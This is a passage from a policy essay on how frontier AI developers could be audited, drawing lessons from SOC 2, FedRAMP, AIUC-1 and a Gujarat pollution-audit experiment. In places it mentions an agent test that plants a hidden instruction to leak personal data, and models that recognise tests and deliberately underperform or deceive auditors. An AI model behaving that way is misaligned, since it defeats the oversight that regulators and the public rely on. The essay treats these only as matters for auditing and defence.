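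Even leaving aside outright fabrication, both methods rely on the company's logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to grade audits of AI agents by their independence, states that "an audit built on self-reported logs is a narrative, not evidence". That goes too far for leavers' accounts, because the company's list can be checked against payroll, but it is much closer to the truth for a developer's tests of its own model, where the same team may run the test, write the log and report the result.

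### Who may read the results

Regulators may read SOC 2 reports, but the OneTrust and Prog Leasing reports limit this to regulators who "have sufficient knowledge and understanding" of the service, the criteria and the limits of internal control. Neither report requires the company to give it to regulators.

An ISO certificate is easier to get, but it is usually about a page long and leaves out the auditors' findings. Federal agencies can read the assessor's results in a FedRAMP package, but FedRAMP's arrangements for agencies do not cover the state offices in California and New York that will receive frontier developers' reports, or the EU's AI Office.

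Neither state's frontier law gives the regulator a right to inspect a developer's records or demand its audit reports. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments. Beyond these, it has only what the developer publishes. The attorney general could presumably obtain more in a lawsuit, but only after someone suspects a violation.

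New York's law has the same gap, but there are two possible ways around it. According to the New York State Senate's text, the new office may consider further reporting requirements. The law also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, renewed every two years. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The listed items mostly concern ownership and contacts, but the office could perhaps use this provision to request SOC 2 reports. The extent of this power will not be clear until the law takes effect.

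Federal law gives no general right to these records either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the House of Representatives only in July 2026.

The EU's regulator is in a stronger position. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to give the AI Office technical documentation on request, including the testing process and evaluation results. Article 91 lets the European Commission request any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include a SOC 2 report if the question is how well a company protects its weights. The accountant's working papers are harder to obtain because they belong to a separate firm. American attestation standards include an interpretation on giving regulators access to such papers, listed in the contents of O'Reilly's *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements*,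 but professional guidance for accountants doesn't give regulators a right to see them.

### What the frontier laws require developers to keep

| Source of the duty | Records | Minimum period | Access for a frontier regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 (Arkansas rule) | Accountant's working papers | 5 years from the report | No general right |
| SB 53 | Unredacted version of anything the developer redacts when publishing | 5 years | No right of inspection |
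| RAISE Act | The same | 5 years | No right of inspection, though the office can add reporting rules |
| EU Code, models | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety mitigations | 10 years after release | AI Office, on request |
| EU Code, incidents | Information gathered in tracking and reporting serious incidents | 5 years | AI Office, through required reports |

The record-keeping duty in the two state laws is narrow. If a developer redacts a paragraph in its published risk summary, it must keep the original for five years. But if it writes a short summary with nothing to redact, neither law requires it to keep the test logs behind the summary. An accountant in Arkansas must keep the papers on 25 closed accounts, while SB 53 sets no period for keeping the raw results of a biological-weapons test.

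New York's RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit before it was amended, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The developer would have had to keep the auditor's report for the life of the model plus five years and send it to the state's homeland security division. The earlier version also called for detailed testing records, according to the news site PYMNTS. The amended text requires neither the audit nor the testing records.

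The EU Code comes closest to what an overseer needs. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must be able to show the AI Office how they tested a model, what they found and which key decisions they made about its risks. The Code requires a detailed description of each evaluation but does not expressly require the raw logs. It requires more for incidents, whose cause the company must trace back to the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them. According to one recital, the reason to keep track beforehand is that the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident.

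The Code lets signatories keep their records of key decisions in different places and compile them when the AI Office asks. Routine audits probably make this easier, because they give companies years of practice at finding tickets for accountants.

### Continuous evidence under FedRAMP 20x

SOC 2 accountants mostly review a finished period, while FedRAMP's 20x route has providers check themselves as they go. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report from a participant in the 20x pilot, describes the older FedRAMP process as manual and tied to a single point in time.

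For access control, the provider first states what it will check, how, and how often. One of FedRAMP's examples is all employees with privileged access who belong to the admin group. A script then pulls the current list from the account system, compares it with the approved list and saves the result in a dated file that other software can read. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires providers to repeat automated checks at least every seven or three days, depending on the FedRAMP level. Providers must check anything that software can't, such as a written procedure, at least every three months.

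Run every three days, the script would check each of our developer's accounts about 120 times a year, whereas the accountant looked at 25 departures. It would catch the account that stayed open for six days but could miss one open for two. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a store for such results that files them by date and locks them, so nobody can later change a recorded failure. A regulator with access to that store could check the results for a particular date without relying on an accountant's sample.

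A faulty script can report a pass every three days for years, so FedRAMP requires assessors to evaluate the validation processes as well as the results. Some things are also not suited to checking by script. In the second pilot phase, according to AWS, providers had to automate checks for at least 70% of the indicators, and people could check the rest. Schellman reports that producing machine-readable documents is the biggest bottleneck for most providers converting from the older route.

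### Could the same methods record model tests?

Audit records could show a regulator some things quite well, including which model a company has deployed. Software can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's files, which changes if anyone alters them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends using this fingerprint to confirm that the deployed model is the one the company tested for safety. The check takes little computation, covers every deployment, and gives a clear pass or fail. It fits easily with FedRAMP 20x, whose *Key Security Indicators* (2026) already favours making changes by redeploying version-controlled resources over modifying them directly. But to be useful, the fingerprint should also cover the filters and instructions around the model, since a company can weaken its safeguards without changing the weights.

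*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents working software that records fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring events in a tamper-evident ledger, in which later changes leave a trace. A company could keep evaluation records in a similar way. If a developer also had to register its test plan in advance, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, it would be much harder to run a dangerous-capability test ten times and report only the most reassuring result. *Audit Trails* leaves it to future experiments to test whether such a ledger changes what companies do.

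An expert would still have to judge whether the recorded tests were any good. There is also no agreed threshold for the software to report a failure. FedRAMP found in its review of the second pilot phase that clearly defined failure criteria sped up reviews considerably. But Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

Safeguard tests also have a sampling problem. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 recorded attacks against each new version of a model, and none succeeds. If those attacks were a random sample of what real attackers try, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of attempts succeed. Over ten million attempts, that could still mean up to 30,000 successes. Real attacks are also more dangerous than a random sample would suggest, because attackers abandon methods that fail and share those that work.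 Automated tests like these are good for detecting when an update has broken a safeguard, but much less useful for predicting whether the safeguard will withstand a new attack.

Routine audits are probably best suited to internal deployment. Whenever staff or automated agents run an unreleased model, the company's systems can record the version, who started the run, what the model had permission to do and whether monitoring was on. A script could then check every run for gaps in monitoring, which would give a regulator much more information than the quarterly summaries that California receives. The company would have to store these records where the model can't alter them, and people or other software would still have to examine what the model did during each run.

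All this evidence is also risky to keep. Agents' logs may contain personal data, and *Who Audits Whom* recommends limiting tamper-evident storage to the records an audit depends on. The raw logs of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would be more dangerous if stolen, because they would give the thief working instructions. A regulator might do better to read those logs on the developer's premises than to hold copies, but in California and New York it would need the developer's permission to visit and read them.

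## Whether today's auditors can learn to audit frontier AI risk

The accountants who examine a developer for SOC 2 already have permission to come in and read the records, which regulators in California and New York lack. They know who runs which system, they have agreed confidentiality terms with the developer, and the staff are used to their questions. If they could extend their work to catastrophic risk, frontier AI oversight would gain a large workforce quickly.

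Accountants' own organisations are confident about AI work in general. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that accountants are well positioned to audit AI, and that audits of how a system functions would probably happen at the developer. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) calls them "uniquely positioned" for this work. Both bodies speak for accountants, so we should expect them to say this whether or not it is true. CPA Canada lists privacy, bias and misuse as its worries, so its claim isn't specifically about catastrophic risk.

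### What carries over from SOC 2 work

Suppose an accounting firm has examined a developer for SOC 2 five years in a row. The developer now wants the firm to check a new claim, that the developer tested whether its latest model could help with biological weapons and followed its own rules before releasing the model.

The firm could do much of this straight away. It could match every test in the plan to a result, compare the dates of the results with the release date, and confirm that whoever approved the release had the authority. It would also want a complete list of tests, including abandoned ones, and would look for a second record to check the list against, such as the log of computing time, just as it would check a list of leavers against payroll.

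Professional duties carry over too. The AICPA's attestation standards require accountants to be independent in fact and appearance, and to maintain expertise in the subject they examine, according to a letter among the public comments published by CPPA, California's privacy regulator. The expertise requirement is a problem for the firm in our example, because an accountant who can't judge a biological test shouldn't sign an opinion on one without help from somebody who can.

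Confidentiality terms from compliance audits carry over imperfectly to model testing. In a SOC 2 examination, the accounting firm protects the company's secrets but keeps few from the company, which wrote the controls and knows roughly what the firm will check. Someone who tests models also has to keep the test questions from the developer. If the developer sees them, it can train the next model on them, deliberately or not, and later scores will mean little. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments that the developer can't observe, and report that developers often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data.

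Developers also have reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. It suggests logging every file a reviewer opens, dividing duties among reviewers and confining some documents to a reading room. A SOC 2 firm may already work under rules like these. But a developer needs to trust a firm much more to give it an unreleased model with the safeguards switched off than to let it read access tickets.

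### What the firm would still lack

The firm in our example couldn't judge whether the biological tests were any good. A tester has to notice when a model does badly because the prompts were poor, or because it has recognised the test and is deliberately underperforming, and SOC 2 work doesn't teach this. The firm can't learn it from a standard either, because no standard for frontier audits is detailed enough.

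It would also have to unlearn the habit of examining only one service. A SOC 2 examination begins by setting a boundary around a service, and the accountant examines nothing outside it. That scope is proper for SOC 2, where the reader is a customer of that service. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the company. For example, a developer may protect its public service with strong logins and usage limits but leave the storage that holds its weights exposed. An auditor may examine the flagship product and miss an internal model with wider permissions. Or a model may refuse dangerous requests in a chat window but still do harm once software connects it to other tools.

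### Schellman's path from SOC 2 to AI agents

Schellman, the audit firm that certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, has gone further into AI auditing than most. It began with SOC reports and other security audits, and was the first firm that ANAB, the American accreditation board, approved to certify companies under the AI standard. According to Sensiba, a competitor, ANAB granted that first accreditation in September 2024, the year after the standard came out. Sensiba received its own in May 2025, and Armanino, another large accounting firm, has since done the same.

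Accounting firms can evidently learn a new standard quickly. But ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like ISO/IEC 27001, so a firm with years of ISO/IEC 27001 experience could mostly apply familiar methods to new documents.

The next, more ambitious step came in February 2026, when Schellman became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions such as sending emails or changing code (Schellman, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has founders from Anthropic and also insures AI agents, developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE.

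AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman collects the audit evidence, writes the detailed report and guides the client through certification. If a company sells an agent that answers customers' emails, AIUC might send the agent a message with a hidden instruction to forward someone's personal data, then record whether the agent did so. Schellman might look for proof that a named person is responsible for the agent and that staff know how to shut it off.

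So the partnership doesn't show that an audit firm has learned to test AI. Schellman kept doing what it was good at, beside another company that does the testing. (It also sells AI red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, so it has some testers of its own. That isn't its job under AIUC-1.)

The accreditation is also different. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 are accredited by a national board that did not write the standard, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors of its own standard. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so AIUC has some reason to test honestly, but a separate accreditor would be better. The Cloud Security Alliance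 (2026) added AIUC-1 to its public assurance registry in June, but it co-developed the standard, so it is not a disinterested judge.

AIUC is also the AICPA's partner in the business-risk certification that Bramwell reported on 19 October 2026. In a notice carried by Targeted News Service a week later, the accounting firm EisnerAmper called the certification "SOC 2 + AIUC-1", described it as a joint venture, and said that EisnerAmper partners helped develop it. The name suggests that a company will be able to get both in one engagement. If so, the AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 criteria, will have added tests of how an AI system behaves to the most familiar routine audit in the software business, which is roughly the kind of extension that optimists predict.

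### Whether AIUC-1 tests for catastrophic risk

AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. For certification, testers run thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, and they test again every quarter. According to Sensiba, AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, which is an improvement on SOC 2, whose criteria date from 2017.

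The accounting firm KPMG put one of its own agents through certification. CFO Dive reports that this involved more than 900 tests, covering made-up answers, conversations in high-risk domains, content safety and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads). According to KPMG, the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The coding companies Cursor and Lovable also hold certificates.

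A heading as broad as societal impact can include catastrophic misuse, and a tester can check whether an agent refuses to help with a weapon. But an overseer of frontier AI also has to know what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals, whether a thief could reach the weights, and how the developer uses the model before release. The overseer can't learn any of this from a certificate for an email agent built on another company's model.

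The standard is unlikely to move far in that direction by itself. Its consortium consists of security chiefs at large companies, and it grew from more than 60 members in February to more than 250 by the time of KPMG's announcement. These members buy AI agents, so it is reasonable for them to want tests for harms to their own companies.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third parties rigorously verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep and secure access to non-public information for both. Audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, so the scope is wider than catastrophic risk.

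They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Who audits | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | One evaluation organisation or small team | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
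| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the model's workings; full safety cases; computing records; interviews across the company | Accredited evaluators, with specialist subcontractors | Problems in systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights of all models; training data; any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
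| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Several independent teams, probably with government | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues want all frontier AI audited to at least AAL-1, and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, given heavy investment.

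At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, which a SOC 2 accountant isn't supposed to do even when checking former employees' accounts. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and look for gaps between policy and practice, as accountants have done for decades. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 therefore depends partly on audit discipline, which evaluators can learn from accountants.

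In the proposal's sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditors report that they "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. Reproducing the evaluations takes people who can run them and recognize when one has gone wrong. Our SOC 2 firm could probably check the release procedure next month, but I doubt that five more years of SOC 2 work would teach it to reproduce the evaluations.

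### The shortage of people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on safety evaluation of frontier AI at the start of 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. By comparison, conventional security auditing is mature and widespread.

The best argument for bringing in routine auditors is probably that they could save specialists' time without having to become specialists. Suppose an AAL-3 audit costs $5 million a year, all of it spent on staff, and a skilled auditor costs $300,000. That pays for about 17 people per developer, or 170 for ten developers, which could be half of everyone in the field. If accountants did half the hours, by tracing decisions, checking records and interviewing managers, the ten audits would need about 85 specialists.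 The accountants' share is a guess, and it would be lower for an audit that is mostly model testing.

The shortage is milder at the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues think the field can likely achieve broad coverage there, especially if it recruits academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

### Checking a company against its own framework

Homewood and colleagues consider compliance reviews, a narrower job that suits accountants better. In these reviews, an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They leave it to separate adequacy reviews to judge whether the framework is good enough. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

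The possible reviewers include the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), evaluation firms such as METR, consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms, law firms and combinations of these. Homewood and colleagues then sketch three versions of a review. A Big Four firm would work alone in the minimalist version, with an evaluation firm in the more ambitious one, and with domain experts in the comprehensive one.

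For the two stronger versions, they suggest turning the framework into a list of controls and checking each one, which is close to how SOC 2 works. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a biological threshold without extra safeguards. The reviewer might break this into three controls: the tests finish before the release decision, the results go to a named safety officer, and that officer can block the release. An accountant can check all three, but if the tests were too easy, the company could pass and still release a dangerous model.

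The minimalist review would add very little. A Big Four firm would look at sources such as public documents and organisation charts, the company would acknowledge that the review had taken place, and the findings would not delay anything.

### What public bodies would have to do

Private firms need not do all of this work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes in high-risk American industries, including aviation, telecommunications, finance and medical software. It divided each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

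Public bodies tended to do more where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risk was uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. All four conditions apply to dangerous capabilities. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to the model's internals. They would leave governance audits, security audits and tests without that access to private firms under public supervision. Firms like Schellman would then have a substantial role, close to the work they already do.

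Such public bodies might need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. One regulator could need about as many people as the entire field had in January 2026. Stein and colleagues call their figures rough first approximations. They describe how the nine regimes divide the work but don't measure which regimes are effective, so the pattern may reflect habit as much as good design.

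Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public oversight, mainly because governments struggle to match private salaries and keep up with the technology. Their staffing figures weaken this argument a little, since the UK institute has more technical staff than METR and Apollo have staff in total. But the institute also has £66 million a year, which few regulators can expect.

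### Three ways to staff a frontier audit

An accounting firm could hire specialists. It already has established procedures, a professional licence it could lose and enough staff to serve many clients. But it would be recruiting from the same few hundred people, so there would be few new evaluators unless the firm also trained some. Many frontier AI experts hold shares in the companies they would audit, which creates a conflict of interest. The partner who signs the report also has to recognise when the specialists are wrong, and hiring them doesn't teach the partner how to do that.

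Specialist evaluators could instead adopt audit discipline. This is probably easier than teaching auditors to evaluate models, because accountants have written their methods down, while evaluation methods change with every generation of models. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND and others founded in December 2025, has made a start with its first standard, AEF-1, which calls for disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules out payment that depends on the result. But a 20-person organisation that spends months learning to document interviews and retain working papers has less time to test models, and it would still be too small to cover every developer.

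A joint team avoids much of this. Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit and contractually binds subcontractors to the same duties. But each member may still assume that another has checked something. The accountants may confirm that the company ran all 14 planned tests, and the evaluators may find the tests well designed, while neither notices that the company ran them on an earlier version of the model. The team has to decide before the work starts who will check which version was tested.

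Joint teams look like the best of these arrangements for now. An accounting firm could sensibly lead a compliance review. If the conclusion depends on what a model can do, an evaluator should lead and sign the report, and the accountants should cover the records in a separate section. However, no division of labour solves the problem that developers choose and pay most of these firms.

How much the accountants would learn from working this way depends on their role in the team. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation scheme with a basic tier in AI systems, audit method and ethics, and separate endorsements in areas such as capability evaluation, information security and biosecurity. Someone from a SOC 2 practice could plausibly earn the basic tier and the security endorsement within a few years. It would probably be quicker to teach a biologist to audit than to prepare an accountant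 for the biosecurity endorsement.

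## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they examine

A developer chooses the accounting firm for its SOC 2 audit, agrees the fee and timetable with it, and can hire another firm the next year if it is unhappy with the first. The customers who rely on the report have no part in these decisions and rarely see the auditor's working papers. Developers hire ISO certification bodies and FedRAMP's third-party assessors on similar terms, although FedRAMP can withdraw its recognition from an assessor.

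This arrangement can weaken an audit even when nobody lies. An accountant might be unsure whether six late account closures are a minor exception or a failed control. Calling them a failed control means an unpleasant meeting and perhaps a lost client, while probably nobody will notice if the accountant calls them a minor exception. An accountant who tests less can also charge less, and so win the work when a company wants a report mainly to close a sale and its customer wants one mainly for the file.

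Other pressures favour honest work. Accountants can lose their licences, some companies want to know where their security is weak, and a careful customer can reject a flimsy report. The best evidence on whether these pressures outweigh the influence of being chosen and paid by the company comes from a study of factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends its findings to the plant and the state regulator.

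The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

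Over two years, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit terms for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Ordinary terms | Experimental terms |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
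| Back-checks (repeat measurements) | None that affected the auditor | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | About 6% |

Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits carried out the back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants audited on ordinary terms, without warning the auditors, to learn how accurate those auditors' reports were.

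Auditors working on ordinary terms reported many readings just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention than readings far below it. The experimental terms cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked on both sets of terms at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of terms, so it can't be explained by some firms being more honest than others.

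The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. This makes sense, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Higher fees alone probably don't explain the result. The researchers estimated that taking proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings, but would have risked a back-check.

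The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks. An auditor with a reputation for leniency would still find clients if plants chose their own auditors, and an assigned auditor couldn't afford to do the work without an adequate fee.

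### What a frontier AI regime could copy

A regulator could copy the system of assigning auditors and paying them centrally with few changes. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose each auditor and set the fee.

Back-checks would suit security records well. For the developer that promises to close former employees' accounts within a day, a second team could take its own list from payroll, draw a fresh sample of 25 and compare its results with the accountant's. Model tests should be easier to repeat than pollution readings in one respect, because a chimney's emissions may change within ten days, while a developer can keep a fingerprinted copy of a model for the second team to test.

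Disagreements between auditors are harder to interpret for AI models than for pollution. If a second laboratory finds twice as much of a pollutant, the first reading is suspect. But if a second team gets much better weapons advice out of a model, the first team may have been lenient or just worse at prompting. Paying auditors for agreement with the back-check would also encourage them to use the methods they expect the back-checkers to use, when an overseer would want them to look for new ones.

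The 20% rate wouldn't suit frontier AI audits either. If each reading has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89% chance of being checked at least once. But an auditor with a single frontier client who slants a single report would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check. With so few developers, it would be better to repeat part of every audit.

Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant's electricity cut off, and it often punished violations when it had evidence of them. Neither California nor New York has a frontier AI law that requires developers to get outside audits or to send audit findings to a regulator, so more truthful auditors might have little effect on what developers do there. The EU's AI Office is better able to act on bad findings.

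Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. One reason for doubt is that a global accounting firm has far more reputation to lose from a false report than the firms in Gujarat, some of which sold reports for as little as $200 to $300, according to auditors and plants. But a small specialist evaluator could depend on one client more than an accounting firm does. If it has 20 staff who each cost $300,000 a year, it needs $6 million, and a single high-assurance audit at $5 million would cover most of that. The evaluator would then find it hard to send that client a damning report.

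### Fast and cheap SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 has developed a price problem like Gujarat's. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools for preparing for the audit, and some promise results in weeks or hours. Most of these vendors aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign the report themselves. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and refer clients to them.

Members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group fear that a few small firms are signing very large numbers of reports, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026). Terry O'Brien of Schellman described reports that are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Sean Linton of EisnerAmper, who chairs the group, said that mid-sized accounting firms face intense pressure on fees.

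A high volume of reports can leave examiners little time for each one. If five examiners each work 1,800 hours a year and together sign 1,000 reports, they have nine hours per report. With 80 controls to test, that is less than seven minutes per control, even with no time set aside for writing the report.

The tools can improve an audit, because an accountant who connects directly to a client's systems gets better evidence than one who collects screenshots. The vendors also argue that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible. The critics work for firms that compete with the cheap ones, so their claims call for some caution. They offer no count of poor reports, so it's hard to say how common the problem is.

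Template reports are still a problem for anyone reusing SOC 2 evidence in AI oversight. A regulator who reads one developer's report can't tell whether the accountant wrote the same test results for 200 other clients.

### The AICPA's response and the limits of peer review

In peer review, outside accountants examine a sample of an accounting firm's engagements. The AICPA's Peer Review Board tightened its approach to SOC 2 in May 2026 (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, 2026).

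Under the new guidance, reviewers often need to examine more than one SOC 2 file. They are to ask how a firm uses outside platforms and whether its timetables are plausible. If the answers are worrying, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm didn't tailor its work to each client. If the work doesn't meet professional standards in all material respects, the reviewer calls the engagement "nonconforming".

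The AICPA also planned that from 1 June its staff would identify upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices and contact the lead reviewers early. In some cases, a subject expert checks the peer reviewer's work.

Comparing five files is a good way to catch templates, since two copies of the same report are enough to raise suspicion, but it is less likely to catch an accountant who varies the wording and skips the tests. The steps in the guidance concern the accounting firm's files, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers went to the plant and measured the pollution again. A peer reviewer could find a neat record of 25 closed accounts and still miss that nobody had looked at them.

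The consequences are also fairly mild. A firm with nonconforming engagements may receive a deficiency in its review report and have to change its quality system or let an outsider review completed work. The working group points out that people can report firms to the state boards of accountancy, which license accountants, but someone has to notice the problem first. The AICPA is considering a quality centre whose badge participating firms could display. The badge might help customers choose, but companies would still select and pay their own auditors.

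### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous former client using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of building its business on sham audits. Two MIT students had left university in 2023 to found Delve, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

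The main allegation in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without independent testing. DeepDelver bases this on leaked documents that include 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them apparently drafts. One sentence about security software appears in 493 of the reports, but this doesn't mean that the reports are 99.8% identical.

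According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak also gave the same test results, including that there had been no significant change in key roles and that no customer had left. This pattern is harder to explain innocently than the first. If each company had a 99% chance of getting through its audit period without a change in key roles, independently of the others, the chance of all 259 doing so would be only about 7%. At a more realistic 90% for each company, it would be practically zero.

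The alleged price also recalls Gujarat. DeepDelver's employer was first quoted $15,000 and was finally offered $6,000 for a package that also included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the entire fee went to the penetration test, it would cover only $30 an hour and leave nothing for the audits.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that it issues no audit reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions. It attributes the overlap between reports to standard sets of controls and describes its prepared policies and board minutes as starting points for customers to edit.

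Standard controls would explain why hundreds of clients made the same promises, and perhaps why auditors tested them in the same way, but not why the results were identical. Placeholder text in drafts could explain the identical results, if the auditors replaced it after doing their tests. But DeepDelver claims to have compared some drafts with the final reports and found no difference apart from the signature. The auditors' working papers would be the best evidence, since they should show whether anyone carried out the tests.

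Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, later conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free re-audits, and halting any automation involved in audits. He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen its data and used it in a smear campaign. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't settle whether the reports were sound.

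The startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. One of the founders described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech. The removal does not establish whether Delve's audits were sound.

### Security incidents and lawsuits

On 24 March 2026, days after the allegations appeared, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used tool that connects software to many AI models. The versions were designed to steal passwords and cloud credentials and were online for about 40 minutes. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. LiteLLM then announced that it would seek new SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits through another platform, with independent auditors.

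The evidence doesn't show that a bad audit led to the attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to another company's security scanner, whose releases attackers had tampered with. LiteLLM also listed weaknesses that made the damage worse, including long-lived credentials and a failure to pin the scanner to a specific version. A thorough auditor might have noticed these, but many companies with respectable auditors have similar weaknesses.

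The attack also reached Mercor, which hires contractors to provide feedback for training AI models. Personal data leaked and Meta paused its work with the company, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that it faced at least seven class actions by late April. One class action connects Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve, according to the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki. The complaints contain allegations, not findings against any of the companies.

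### Do frontier developers avoid the problem by using established auditors?

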